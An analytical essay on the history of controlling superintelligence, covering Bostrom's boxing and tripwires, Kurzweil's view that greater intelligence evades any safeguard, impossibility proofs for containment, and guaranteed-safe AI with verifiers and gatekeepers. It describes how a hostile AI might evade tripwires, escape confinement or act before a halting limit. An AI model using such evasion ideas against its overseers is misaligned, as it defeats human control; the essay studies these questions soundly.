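Bostrom divided the methods for controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. He listed four methods of each kind.

| Method | Group | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Capability | Cut the machine off from the world | Somebody has to read its output |
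| Incentives | Capability | Make cooperation pay | Fails once it can take what it wants |
| Stunting | Capability | Limit its speed, memory or knowledge | Makes it less useful |
| Tripwires | Capability | Shut it down automatically at signs of danger | It may learn to avoid them |
| Direct specification | Motivation | Write out its rules or goals | Nobody can state them well enough |
| Domesticity | Motivation | Give it modest ambitions, such as answering questions | "Modest" is hard to define |
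| Indirect normativity | Motivation | Tell it how to work out the right goals | It may follow the procedure wrongly |
| Augmentation | Motivation | Improve a mind that already has decent motives | The motives may change along the way |

Bostrom classes Asimov's laws as motivation selection because they are part of the robot's goals. Vinge had treated such rules as another kind of confinement. Bostrom's grouping is better for a machine that has adopted the rules as its own goals, but Vinge's is better if the machine only tolerates them as constraints.

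Bostrom considered capability control a temporary, auxiliary measure, because people will eventually have to get a superintelligence's motives right unless they mean to keep it locked up forever. He agreed with Yudkowsky on this, but gave confinement a more definite purpose, which was to limit the damage while people find out whether they have got the motives right.

Combining the groups and multiplying their risks assumes that the failures are independent, the same assumption that made Drexler's bridge look so safe. Under that assumption, if there is a 10% chance that the machine's goals are bad and a 10% chance that the box fails, the chance of both is 1%. But a machine with bad goals may work constantly on getting out, while one with good goals has little reason to try. If the box fails 90% of the time against a machine that is trying to get out, the combined risk is 9%, and the box has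 removed only a tenth of the danger.

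## Kurzweil's claim that no protection is absolute, 2005–2026

Nine years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Kurzweil was less hopeful about restraining strong AI. He wrote in chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, which covers the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics: "Inherently there will be no absolute protection against strong AI" (p. 420).

That claim is modest by itself, but on page 424 Kurzweil went much further. He wrote that "no purely technical strategy" is workable against a dangerous strong AI, because greater intelligence "will always find a way" around whatever a lesser intelligence devises. A safeguard can be workable without being absolute, so he needed a stronger argument on page 424 than on page 420, but he used much the same one for both.

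### Defences that run out at the top

Kurzweil expected engineered viruses to become a danger first, then self-copying nanobots (robots too small to see), and then strong AI. He also expected each new technology to protect people from the one before. He thought nanobots would be able to destroy any virus in the 2020s, and strong AI would later keep defences ahead of malicious nanobots. But people would have no more capable technology to defend them against a hostile strong AI.

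Kurzweil calculated how quickly a nanobot attack could consume all living things. He estimated that they contain 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that a nanobot needs about a million, so 10³⁹ nanobots would use them all up. A single nanobot reaches that number in about 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, a figure he took from Freitas, this takes about three and a half hours. His carbon estimate is much too high, because life on Earth holds roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3 × 10⁴⁰ atoms. But he was right that the exact number hardly matters, since correcting it removes only 15 doublings, or 25 minutes.

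In practice the destruction would take weeks, because nanobots travel slowly. A cleverer attacker would first spread them around the world at a concentration too low to notice, then set them to multiply. Fifty doublings would complete the destruction in about ninety minutes. Kurzweil concluded that people need a nanobot immune system in place beforehand, and that it would eventually have to copy itself to keep up.

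Kurzweil acknowledges this awkwardness in an imaginary conversation in the book. Charles Darwin remarks that the defending nanobots look just like the first stage of the attack, and asks what happens if a hacker changes their software. Kurzweil answers that "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" and then says that strong AI will be smart enough to help with the defences. Another guest, the legendary machine-breaker Ned Ludd, adds that this assumes the AI is "on our side."

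Kurzweil (2006) said more bluntly, "Basically the solution has to be more intelligent than the challenge." If a system is more intelligent than you and wants to destroy you, he said, "there is really not much you can do about it."

The technologies haven't arrived in the order Kurzweil expected. The 2020s are more than half over and nobody has built nanobots that destroy viruses, while AI has advanced very fast. People may therefore face strong AI without that nanotechnology. Kurzweil also took some encouragement from the SARS outbreak of 2003, when researchers sequenced the virus in 31 days, compared with 15 years for HIV, and quarantine helped to contain it. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus within two weeks of the first public reports, but the disease still killed millions, because better technology is of limited use when a threat arrives before the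 defences against it.

### The argument step by step

Kurzweil never set out his case against strong AI as a list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. To stop a threat, people need something more intelligent than the threat.
2. A strong AI that improves itself will be more intelligent than people and everything else they have.
3. Greater intelligence always finds a way around measures that a lesser intelligence devised.
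4. So if such an AI is hostile, people can't stop it.
5. Nobody today can devise a strategy that will "absolutely ensure" that AI has human ethics and values.
6. So there is no absolute protection against strong AI.

Step 1 is plausible when the gap in intelligence is very wide, but false when the gap is small. Detectives catch criminals who are as clever as they are, because there are more detectives and they can search houses and tap phones. Step 2 is nearly true by definition for people, but it may not hold for other machines. If several strong AIs exist and only one is hostile, the rest may be its equals.

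Kurzweil offered little support for step 3. Shortly before page 410 he wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". On page 420 he added that intelligent entities have, "by definition", the cleverness to overcome barriers like Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which a machine can't copy itself without instructions from a central computer. A definition can't settle whether they would succeed, since people are intelligent by any definition and a well-run prison still holds most of its inmates until their sentences end. He could fairly have said that nobody can control intelligence perfectly, but that leaves open how well people can control it.

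Steps 5 and 6 also differ on whether the problem could ever be solved. Kurzweil wrote that it was "infeasible today" to make sure of an AI's values, which allows that somebody might later work out how, whereas "inherently" rules this out. He could infer the second claim from the first only if step 3 applied to an AI's values as well as to the barriers around it.

He was more patient with imperfect protection when he wrote about nanotechnology. He admitted that a determined attacker could get past the broadcast architecture, for example by giving a nanobot enough memory to keep its copying instructions. "This doesn't mean that protection is impossible," he wrote, since each layer works against attackers up to a certain level of sophistication. He wanted the defences to stay ahead, or at least "no more than a quick step behind". (Against a ninety-minute attack, a quick step behind is probably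 too late.)

Kurzweil treated strong AI differently because an AI that redesigns itself could exceed any fixed level of sophistication. But it wouldn't do so immediately. The earliest strong AIs will presumably be only a little more intelligent than people, and a layer of protection that works against them gives people more time, even if it would be useless against their successors.

### A cipher that no intelligence can break

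Taken literally, step 3 is false. Wiener's unbeatable noughts-and-crosses program is one counterexample. A more practical one is the one-time pad, a cipher that spies and diplomats have used for about a century.

The sender and the receiver share a key, a list of random letters as long as the message. The sender treats each letter as a number from 0 (A) to 25 (Z) and adds the key to the message letter by letter, going back to 0 after 25. With the key QBXK, the word STAY becomes IUXI. The receiver subtracts the key and gets STAY back.

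Trying every possible key won't help an eavesdropper who intercepts IUXI. The key UFTV turns the same four letters into OPEN, and exactly one key produces each of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. All the keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns only how long the message is. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that this holds however much computing power the eavesdropper has. A superintelligence would learn no more than anyone else, because the intercepted letters contain no other information about the message.

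The proof assumes that the key is random, that both sides keep it secret and that they never use it twice. People often break these rules. During the Second World War, Soviet officials issued some pages of their pads in duplicate, and American codebreakers used the mistake to read all or part of nearly 3,000 messages. A superintelligence could get a message's contents without breaking the cipher by tricking the clerk who keeps the keys, or by reading the text on the sender's screen before the sender encrypts it.

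Kurzweil came close to applying this test himself when he considered encrypting the nanobots' copying instructions. He doubted that it would work because people had so easily defeated the copy protection on music files. But a music player has to decrypt a song to play it, so the customer's own machine contains the key. Those cases show only that encryption fails when the attacker already has the key. Nanobots would have the same weakness, because a nanobot has to decrypt its instructions before it can follow them, and an attacker could capture one.

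The one-time pad does a single narrow job, and nobody can build a useful AI system entirely from parts like it, because somebody has to read the system's output. Most of Kurzweil's worry still holds if safeguards fail "usually, given enough time and contact with people" rather than "always". But the weaker claim gives engineers a reason to look for better safeguards, which would be pointless if all of them had to fail. If some last much longer than others, engineers can work out which, and depend less on human operators.

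### Markets, shared values and merger

Kurzweil had a fairly concrete programme for the other dangers. He had advised Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, and he wanted random blood tests for unknown pathogens and temporary moratoriums where necessary. On page 424 he admitted that none of this would be adequate against strong AI. He wrote that the main strategy there should be to make AI more likely to reflect values such as liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, and that the best way to do that was to foster those values in society. "If this sounds vague, it is," he added.

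Kurzweil also called the strategy "certainly not foolproof", and in 2006 he repeated that it wasn't foolproof but said it was "really the best we can do". He expected the values to reach the machines through the market and through the merger of humans and machines.

He called his argument for the market subtle and didn't spell it out. He seems to have meant that companies release AI in small steps, and at each step customers reject the products that harm or disappoint them, so the developers who prosper are those whose machines do what people want. Secret government programmes, and the underground projects he expected to appear alongside them, would escape this test.

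The market tests products by trial and error, which works reasonably well for faults that customers can see and survive. But earlier in the same chapter, Kurzweil agreed with Bostrom that people can't rely on trial and error to deal with existential risks. Buyers also have little reason to reject a product that harms only strangers, as when the factory that makes it poisons a river.

The argument also holds only if the steps are small and slow enough for people to judge each one. Yet in 2006 Kurzweil described strong AI as a system that improves its own design in a loop that "could ultimately be very rapid". If a system improved itself once a day and its owner released a product every six months, it would go through about 180 versions between releases. Customers would judge only the last of them, and a hostile version could act before the release.

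Kurzweil used "merger" to mean that people and machines would stop being separate. Doctors already put implants in brains to treat disease. He expected nanobots to come next. They would travel in the bloodstream, connect with nerve cells, and improve memory and thought until the machine part of a person did most of the thinking. He wrote on page 420 that strong AI will reflect our values "because it will be us", so on this view it won't be an opponent.

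Kurzweil thought machines would resemble people because engineers would build them by copying how the brain works. He expected engineers to fully understand this by the late 2020s, but neuroscientists are still very far from doing so. Instead of copying the brain, AI developers trained their systems on human writing, from which the systems pick up vices as well as values.

Even if the merger happens, it may not protect anyone for long. Kurzweil forecast that by the 2040s the machine part of a person would be billions of times more capable than the biological part. It is hard to see why the biological part's values would go on governing the machine part. He expected a "postbiological era" to follow, and his only comment on human values in that era was that "it is to be hoped" they will remain influential.

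The merger also poses a security problem. Kurzweil warned that someone could use nanobots in people's bodies to influence or even control their thoughts and actions, and that hackers could take over nanobots already there, but he did not connect these risks to the merger. A hostile strong AI would presumably be an excellent hacker, and the merger would give it direct access to the minds of the people who most needed to resist it.

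Being "us" is not much of a guarantee in any case. In the same chapter, Kurzweil listed Stalin's tanks and Hitler's trains among the dangers of technology, and the people who used them were human too. He ended his programme by urging people to advance human values despite "an apparent lack of consensus on what those values should be". Until people agree on more of those values, a machine that faithfully reflects them will also reflect the disagreements.

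### Hibbard's reply

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) called the book good but said it didn't adequately address the dangers of AI. He was puzzled that its section on dangers (pages 397 to 400) had scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI.

He objected mainly to the sentence on page 424. It isn't true, he wrote, if people "design greater intelligence to not want to circumvent protective measures". Step 3 assumes that the machine is trying to get out, which a friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense would not do.

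Kurzweil's own remedy also depends on what the machine wants. An AI that has absorbed decent values from society is safe because it doesn't want to hurt people. But a lesser intelligence made those values, just as it makes walls. If a greater intelligence always got around what a lesser one had made, it would get around those values too, and Kurzweil's advice to foster them would be pointless. So he couldn't consistently apply step 3 to values, and without doing so he had no argument that protection is "inherently" impossible.

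Kurzweil could still argue that nobody yet knew how to give a machine the right values and be certain it had them. Hibbard had no answer to that. He referred readers to his own writing on designing such machines, but by 2012 he had found a serious error in his original design.

Hibbard also objected to the word "us". He asked "But which of us?" and answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everybody else later "if they allow it". He thought unregulated AI would extend existing military and economic competition between people. The gaps in intelligence between people could become wider than the gap between people and their pets, and the most intelligent would treat the rest accordingly. Kurzweil had named respect for human consciousness as one of his basic principles (page 374), but Hibbard thought such a society would respect people according to their intelligence. He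 wanted the public to hear about this and choose before it was too late.

He found some encouragement on page 470, where Kurzweil quoted a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore. The adviser expected most Americans would not tolerate an elite uploading itself into a "cyberspace paradise".

Hibbard applied the argument from "us" to nuclear weapons. People build and control those too, so by the same reasoning they would reflect our values and would need no regulation. He was sure Kurzweil wouldn't have preferred an open market in them. He also pointed out that on 17 October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy had argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil therefore preferred secrecy to openness for viruses, although Hibbard thought AI much more dangerous than viruses or nuclear weapons.

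Kurzweil could repeat Drexler's point that AI research is much harder to police than nuclear weapons, and add that a genome is one document that a few laboratories can withhold. That is a good reason to doubt that governments could keep strong AI secret, but it does not show that an unregulated market would be safe. Hibbard actually demanded rules that people agree on collectively, at least in democracies, with some effort to extend them to other countries. He complained that Kurzweil, in answering his critics in chapter 9, asked only whether regulation would slow technology down and never whether AI should be regulated.

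Finally, Hibbard accepted that some people would break the rules and build machines with other values. He proposed putting resources into AIs that comply, so that they could help "detect and eliminate" those that don't. Kurzweil had suggested police nanobots for much the same purpose. Hibbard's proposal fills the gap at the top of Kurzweil's series of defences, because the defender no longer has to be more intelligent than the attacker, and equal intelligence with more computers may be enough.

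How well this would work depends on how quickly a hostile machine can do serious damage. Suppose people start 200 forbidden projects a year and the compliant AIs catch 99% of them, missing two. If those two need several years to become dangerous, the searchers have more chances to find them, though a project missed in the first year is probably harder to find than most. If they need only ninety minutes, even two could do serious damage before the searchers find them.

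Hibbard's own question applies to the police as well. Whoever runs the compliant AIs would have more power than any government has ever had, and everybody else would need some way to check what those AIs were really complying with. (Researchers have since begun to measure how well weaker systems can oversee stronger ones.)

### What changed in 2014 and 2024

Kurzweil later gave more space to engineering and governance. In *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, published by TIME on 19 December 2014, he suggested clearly defining the mission of each AI program and building in "encrypted safeguards to prevent unauthorized uses". The second suggestion is odd given how doubtful he was about encryption in 2005. Such safeguards are also meant to stop people from misusing an AI, and would not protect against an AI that is itself dangerous. He called work on "human governance and social institutions"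 the most important way to keep AI safe.

In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) repeated that advice almost word for word and added much about research. He doubted that an AI's explanations would be enough to make it safe, because people won't be able to follow most of a superintelligence's reasons. Even the best human Go player wouldn't fully understand the strategy of a program far above his level. Kurzweil thought research on "eliciting latent knowledge" was promising. Its purpose is to make an AI answer questions with all the relevant information it has, instead of what it thinks people want to hear.

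That would help even if people never understood the machine's reasoning. An operator who can't follow a plan of ten thousand steps can still ask whether it will kill anybody, and an honest yes is reason enough to stop the plan. But eliciting latent knowledge is a technical strategy, and in 2005 Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy was workable. He also called intelligence impossible to control. In 2024 he wrote that "we are not doomed to failure in controlling these perils". The later position is better, although the essay doesn't mention the change.

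He was also friendlier to governments. He had attended the 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, and he saw some of them in the voluntary commitments that American AI companies made in July 2023 and in President Biden's executive order a few months later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He welcomed the European Union's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritise safe AI development. He wrote that early regulation would inevitably make mistakes, and that the important thing was how quickly policymakers could learn from them. This approach is sensible for most of what AI does, but it again relies on trial and error.

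Kurzweil still appeals to the market in the essay, though he now calls this "one hopeful argument". A few paragraphs earlier, he warns that superintelligence could be decisive in war, so military powers have strong incentives to race for it and may neglect safety as they do. Armies are also customers for AI, and they want different things from it than families or hospitals do.

Kurzweil's idea of a merger between humans and AI hasn't changed much. He still says AI will reflect our values because in an important sense "it will *be* us". In the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer*, written while he worked at Google, he describes the merger as adding layers of virtual neurons "in the cloud" to our brains. Someone has to own the computers in that cloud, so part of each person's mind would run on a company's machines. Hibbard's question, "which of us?", is harder to answer for this version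 than for the nanobots Kurzweil described in 2005.

Kurzweil's dates also leave a gap during which merging with AI could not protect people. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029. His essay puts the first additions to human thinking in the 2030s, but the publisher's summary of the book says that AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s and that people will be able to connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Depending on which date is right, people would live alongside machines at or above their own level for between one and sixteen years before they could merge with them.

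At the end of the essay, Kurzweil says that the powers of AI should be "broadly distributed" so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. This is a better answer to Hibbard than anything in the 2005 book, but it conflicts with his view on the influenza genome. If an AI can help design a virus, giving it to everybody also gives it to the people who shouldn't have the genome.

Kurzweil supports his optimism with the example of nuclear weapons. When he was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and he credits humanity's wisdom with preventing it. In 2005, however, he reported that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33% and 50%. If Kennedy was right, the world's survival owes a good deal to luck.

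## Mathematical limits and attempts at proof, 2012–2026

Kurzweil never proved that a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one's safeguards. From 2012, several computer scientists tried to settle the question with mathematics. Some looked for a proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence, and others for ways to prove that a particular machine is safe.

Yampolskiy took up confinement in 2012, nearly two decades after Vinge had dismissed it. He suggested letting a confined AI answer only yes-or-no questions, so that it couldn't argue with its keepers or give them a blueprint. This greatly slows the flow of information from the AI, but twenty answers can pick out one of 1,048,576 possibilities, so patient keepers still end up following detailed advice. He concluded that an AI "should never be let out of the confinement 'box' regardless of circumstances".

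Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for similar pessimism in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). In the journal version (2021), they quoted Yampolskiy's conclusion and asked whether experts who had a superintelligence in a perfect box could ever verify that it was harmless. They answered no, because of a theorem Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem and the harm-checker

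A program halts if it eventually stops by itself. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, and one that counts upwards for ever doesn't. Other programs are much harder to judge, such as one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. It passes 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3) and 8 (3 + 5), and computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. To know whether the program ever stops, you would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742.

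The halting problem is to write a single checker that correctly predicts, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Turing proved that nobody can. If you had such a checker, you could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and halting if the prediction is "loops". The checker is therefore wrong about this program. Improving the checker doesn't help, because you can build a new program of the same kind from the improved checker.

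Alfonseca and colleagues extended the proof from halting to harm:

1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm-checker, which correctly reports whether any given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful, such as opening the valves on a tank of chlorine.
3. The new program opens the valves only if T halts, because otherwise it never gets past T.
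4. The harm-checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T halts.
5. This works for every T, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

If T is the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, the harm-checker must settle the conjecture to determine whether the valves will open.

The same argument applies to behavior other than harm. If the valves were replaced with an instruction to print the letter X, the same steps would show that no checker can always tell whether a program will ever print an X. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that this limit holds for every property of what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out that, by the same theorem, no general test can tell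 whether a program is superintelligent.

They extended the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on data as complex as the state of the world. They concluded that containment is "incomputable". The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the result, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, was easy to understand but claimed far more than the theorem shows.

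### What the theorem leaves open

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which objected that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable, and engineers have proved useful properties of much larger programs, including an operating system.

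This objection is correct and had been made before. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) applied the halting problem to machine ethics and noted that an algorithm may still give the right answer for some inputs.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such questions are with the "busy beaver" problem, one case of which has since been solved. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with a given number of internal states. No single method can find the busy beaver for every number of states. In 2021 they wrote that nobody knew the answer for five states, because all attempts to show that about 40 machines never halt had failed. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled the five-state case, which has about 17 trillion possible machines, with a proof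 that a computer checked line by line. People can thus answer particular cases of an "undecidable" question, sometimes with years of work. But Alfonseca and colleagues were right that the difficulty grows without limit as the machines get bigger, and a superintelligence would be vastly bigger than a five-state machine.

A checker may also reject any program it can't decide. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 programs, and a checker proves that 600 are harmless and 100 are harmful but can't decide the other 300. If it lets only the 600 run, nobody comes to harm, even if ten of the undecided programs would have been deadly. But people also lose the 290 harmless programs among the undecided, some of which may have been valuable.

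Alfonseca and colleagues called a machine "containable" only if the control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. This definition excludes a strategy that never lets the machine do anything, although that would keep people perfectly safe. Their theorem shows that no checker can both stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. It doesn't rule out a checker that stops every harmful program but also blocks some harmless ones.

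The 2021 version added a concession that people would at best face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. This is true, but all the errors can be refusals of harmless programs. Engineers who formally verify software already treat code they can't verify as unsafe.

Alfonseca and colleagues had a better argument for thinking that refusals would rule out too much useful work. Engineers can verify the programs that schedule trains because they keep those programs simple. People would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, which require much richer programs and information about the whole world. This is a judgment about engineering that may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. CSER replied that developers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since nobody needs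 it to solve arbitrary problems. In practice, however, developers have built AI agents that routinely write and run new programs.

CSER also conceded that a system can be predictable in principle and still be too complicated for anyone to predict. This is a much more realistic worry than the halting problem. Engineers often lose control of a program because nobody had time to read the code, and rarely because its behaviour is undecidable.

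Alfonseca made modest claims about the result. He told Yuan (2021), a reporter for the technology site Synced, that if people never build human-level AI, the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise". He also asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Others still draw stronger conclusions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a paper from April 2026, uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will be irreducibly unpredictable. CSER's reply also applies here, because a theorem about a whole class of systems doesn't show that every useful fact about one of them is unknowable.

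### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, proposed that developers build only machines that are certain to halt, since a checker can't tell whether an arbitrary program will. They accepted that Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary AI systems but argued that developers could start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. Developers could build infinitely many different systems this way, all with the proven properties.

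An ordinary neural network already halts, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with a fixed amount of arithmetic. In principle, an inspector could therefore run it on every possible input and check each output with a "judge", a program that encodes what people consider acceptable. In practice, there are far too many inputs to try. A message of only 125 characters has 1,000 bits, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 10³⁰¹.

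Melo and colleagues suggested a less demanding method, running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any rejected output with a harmless default. Every released output then satisfies the judge, whatever the network's objective.

The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they acknowledged that writing the judge would be the main difficulty. Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about this problem for years. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss a plan spread over many harmless-looking outputs, such as twenty separate orders for ordinary chemicals.

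The halting problem returns when AI systems run in loops. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time and may never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and that loop needs a limit too. An earlier draft of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggested a counter that forces the system into a final state, with few enough final states (about 32) for human specialists to examine each one carefully. It also suggested a penalty for running too long that would be larger than any reward the system could earn. The counter is the better idea, because the penalty works only if the system actually tries to avoid it.

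The title of the published paper overstates what the method achieves. Melo and colleagues acknowledged in the draft that a machine that always halts isn't necessarily aligned, and that halting only makes it possible in principle to determine whether it is. A machine can also do a lot of damage before it halts. For example, a program limited to one hour could still open the chlorine valves in the first minute.

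### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy drew a much broader conclusion than Alfonseca and colleagues. In a 2020 paper and in his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argued that nobody can fully control an advanced AI. He distinguished four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
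- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to a gym because the exercise would do him good.

As a self-driving car's judgment improves, its passenger decides less. Yampolskiy argued that explicit control is dangerous, that delegated control leaves people with no control at all, and that anything in between has some of both problems. Wiener had similarly doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient.

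Yampolskiy also used a paradox to show that no machine can obey every possible order. A machine ordered to disobey can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This is correct but hardly matters, since most owners would be satisfied with a machine that obeyed every other order.

His other arguments are more serious. He collected results from several fields on what people can't predict, explain or verify about AI systems, and put the burden of proof on those who say control is possible. He has compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because safety would have to hold through every future upgrade and attack. In interviews he has put the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

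CSER's objection applies to the parts of his argument that rest on undecidability. Melo and colleagues cite his work among the impossibility results but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that developers should build systems they can verify from the start. Hibbard's reply to Kurzweil is also relevant, because a machine that doesn't want to escape control poses a different problem from one that does.

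The comparison with perpetual motion also assumes that the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough to keep the total risk small. Yampolskiy could answer that he sees no reason to expect such a fall while the machines keep getting more capable. That worry is reasonable, but it is a forecast about engineers and machines, and no theorem makes it 99% likely. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger, since a company that wants to build something that could kill everyone should have to show why it won't.

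### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro argued that the only path to controllable human-level AI is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. Their plan includes "provable contracts", which permit an action only with a proof that it meets stated rules, and hardware that runs only compliant programs. Melo and colleagues describe their own result as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's position.

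The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. People can let an untrusted superintelligence search for a proof, then check it with a small program they fully understand. The program rejects a wrong proof, however clever the machine that wrote it. Kurzweil's claim fails here too, because in this narrow task the lesser intelligence can reliably catch the greater one's mistakes and lies.

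David Dalrymple, a software engineer, set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), written with Tegmark, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and others. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

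In an invented example, a program controls the gate of a dam. The wall is 40 metres high and the lake has an area of one square kilometre. In the world model, at most 500 cubic metres of water flow in each second, the open gate releases 600 cubic metres each second, and the gate takes 20 minutes to open. The specification is that water never goes over the wall. The program starts to open the gate when the water reaches 38 metres.

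In the worst case, no water leaves during those 20 minutes and 600,000 cubic metres flow in, raising the lake by 0.6 metres to 38.6 metres. After that, more water leaves than arrives, and the level falls. So the verifier can prove that the water never goes over the wall, and the proof would hold even if a hostile superintelligence had written the program.

Now suppose a storm brings 900 cubic metres of water a second. The lake rises by 1.08 metres while the gate opens, then by another 1.08 metres an hour, and goes over the wall about 70 minutes after the gate started to move. The proof contains no mistake, but it relied on the engineers' assumption that such a storm wouldn't happen.

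They could have assumed a bigger storm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this kind of caution where feasible, so that the model covers more than will really happen. But then they would have to keep the lake lower and would have less water for the dry season. The model only has to describe whatever affects whether the specification is met, which is manageable for a dam. But when a machine advises governments or designs medicines, almost anything could affect whether people come to harm.

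### When the proof is right and the system fails

Wi-Fi is a real example of a system that was insecure despite a correct security proof. In 2005 researchers published a proof that the encryption key stays secret when a device and a router exchange messages to agree on it. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter, so the device encrypted new data in the same way as old data, which is much like using a one-time pad twice. The key did remain secret, as the 2005 proof said it would, but the model used in the proof did not include when a device should install the key.

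Anyone trying to contain a superintelligence would face the same problem on a much larger scale. They would need to write down everything that matters, and a superintelligence might be very good at finding what they left out. A specification such as "no human comes to harm" also has the difficulties with "human" and "harm" that Clarke found in Asimov's stories. Asking the machine to write the specification doesn't help much, because people would then have to check that it matches what they meant.

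Learning the world model from data makes its assumptions harder to see. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans, and later updates can preserve them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models that people can also analyse formally, with a measured error between the detailed model and a simpler one used for proofs. That would help with errors people know how to measure, but nobody can measure the error caused by something missing from both models.

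Proofs are still useful. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has a proof that its code meets its specification. Ammann, who directs a British research programme on such methods, notes that verified components including seL4 withstood long attempts by professional attackers to break them, even aboard a helicopter with people in it (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). But seL4 has only about 9,000 lines of code, and its developers spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof and its tools. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Proofs about the small programs that an AI writes are therefore much more realistic than a proof about the AI itself, and engineers can use them as part of the evidence in a safety case.

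### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple had a chance to test the approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme has been running since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

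In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general-purpose systems would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned funding call for applications such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main focus. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

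Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. She wants tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software while people review the specifications. She acknowledges that the specifications and the assumptions around them remain a weak point, because trust comes to depend on them as machines do more of the proving. One part of the programme therefore studies how people can examine them, for example with software that searches for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Another part would monitor a working system for signs that the world no longer matches the model.

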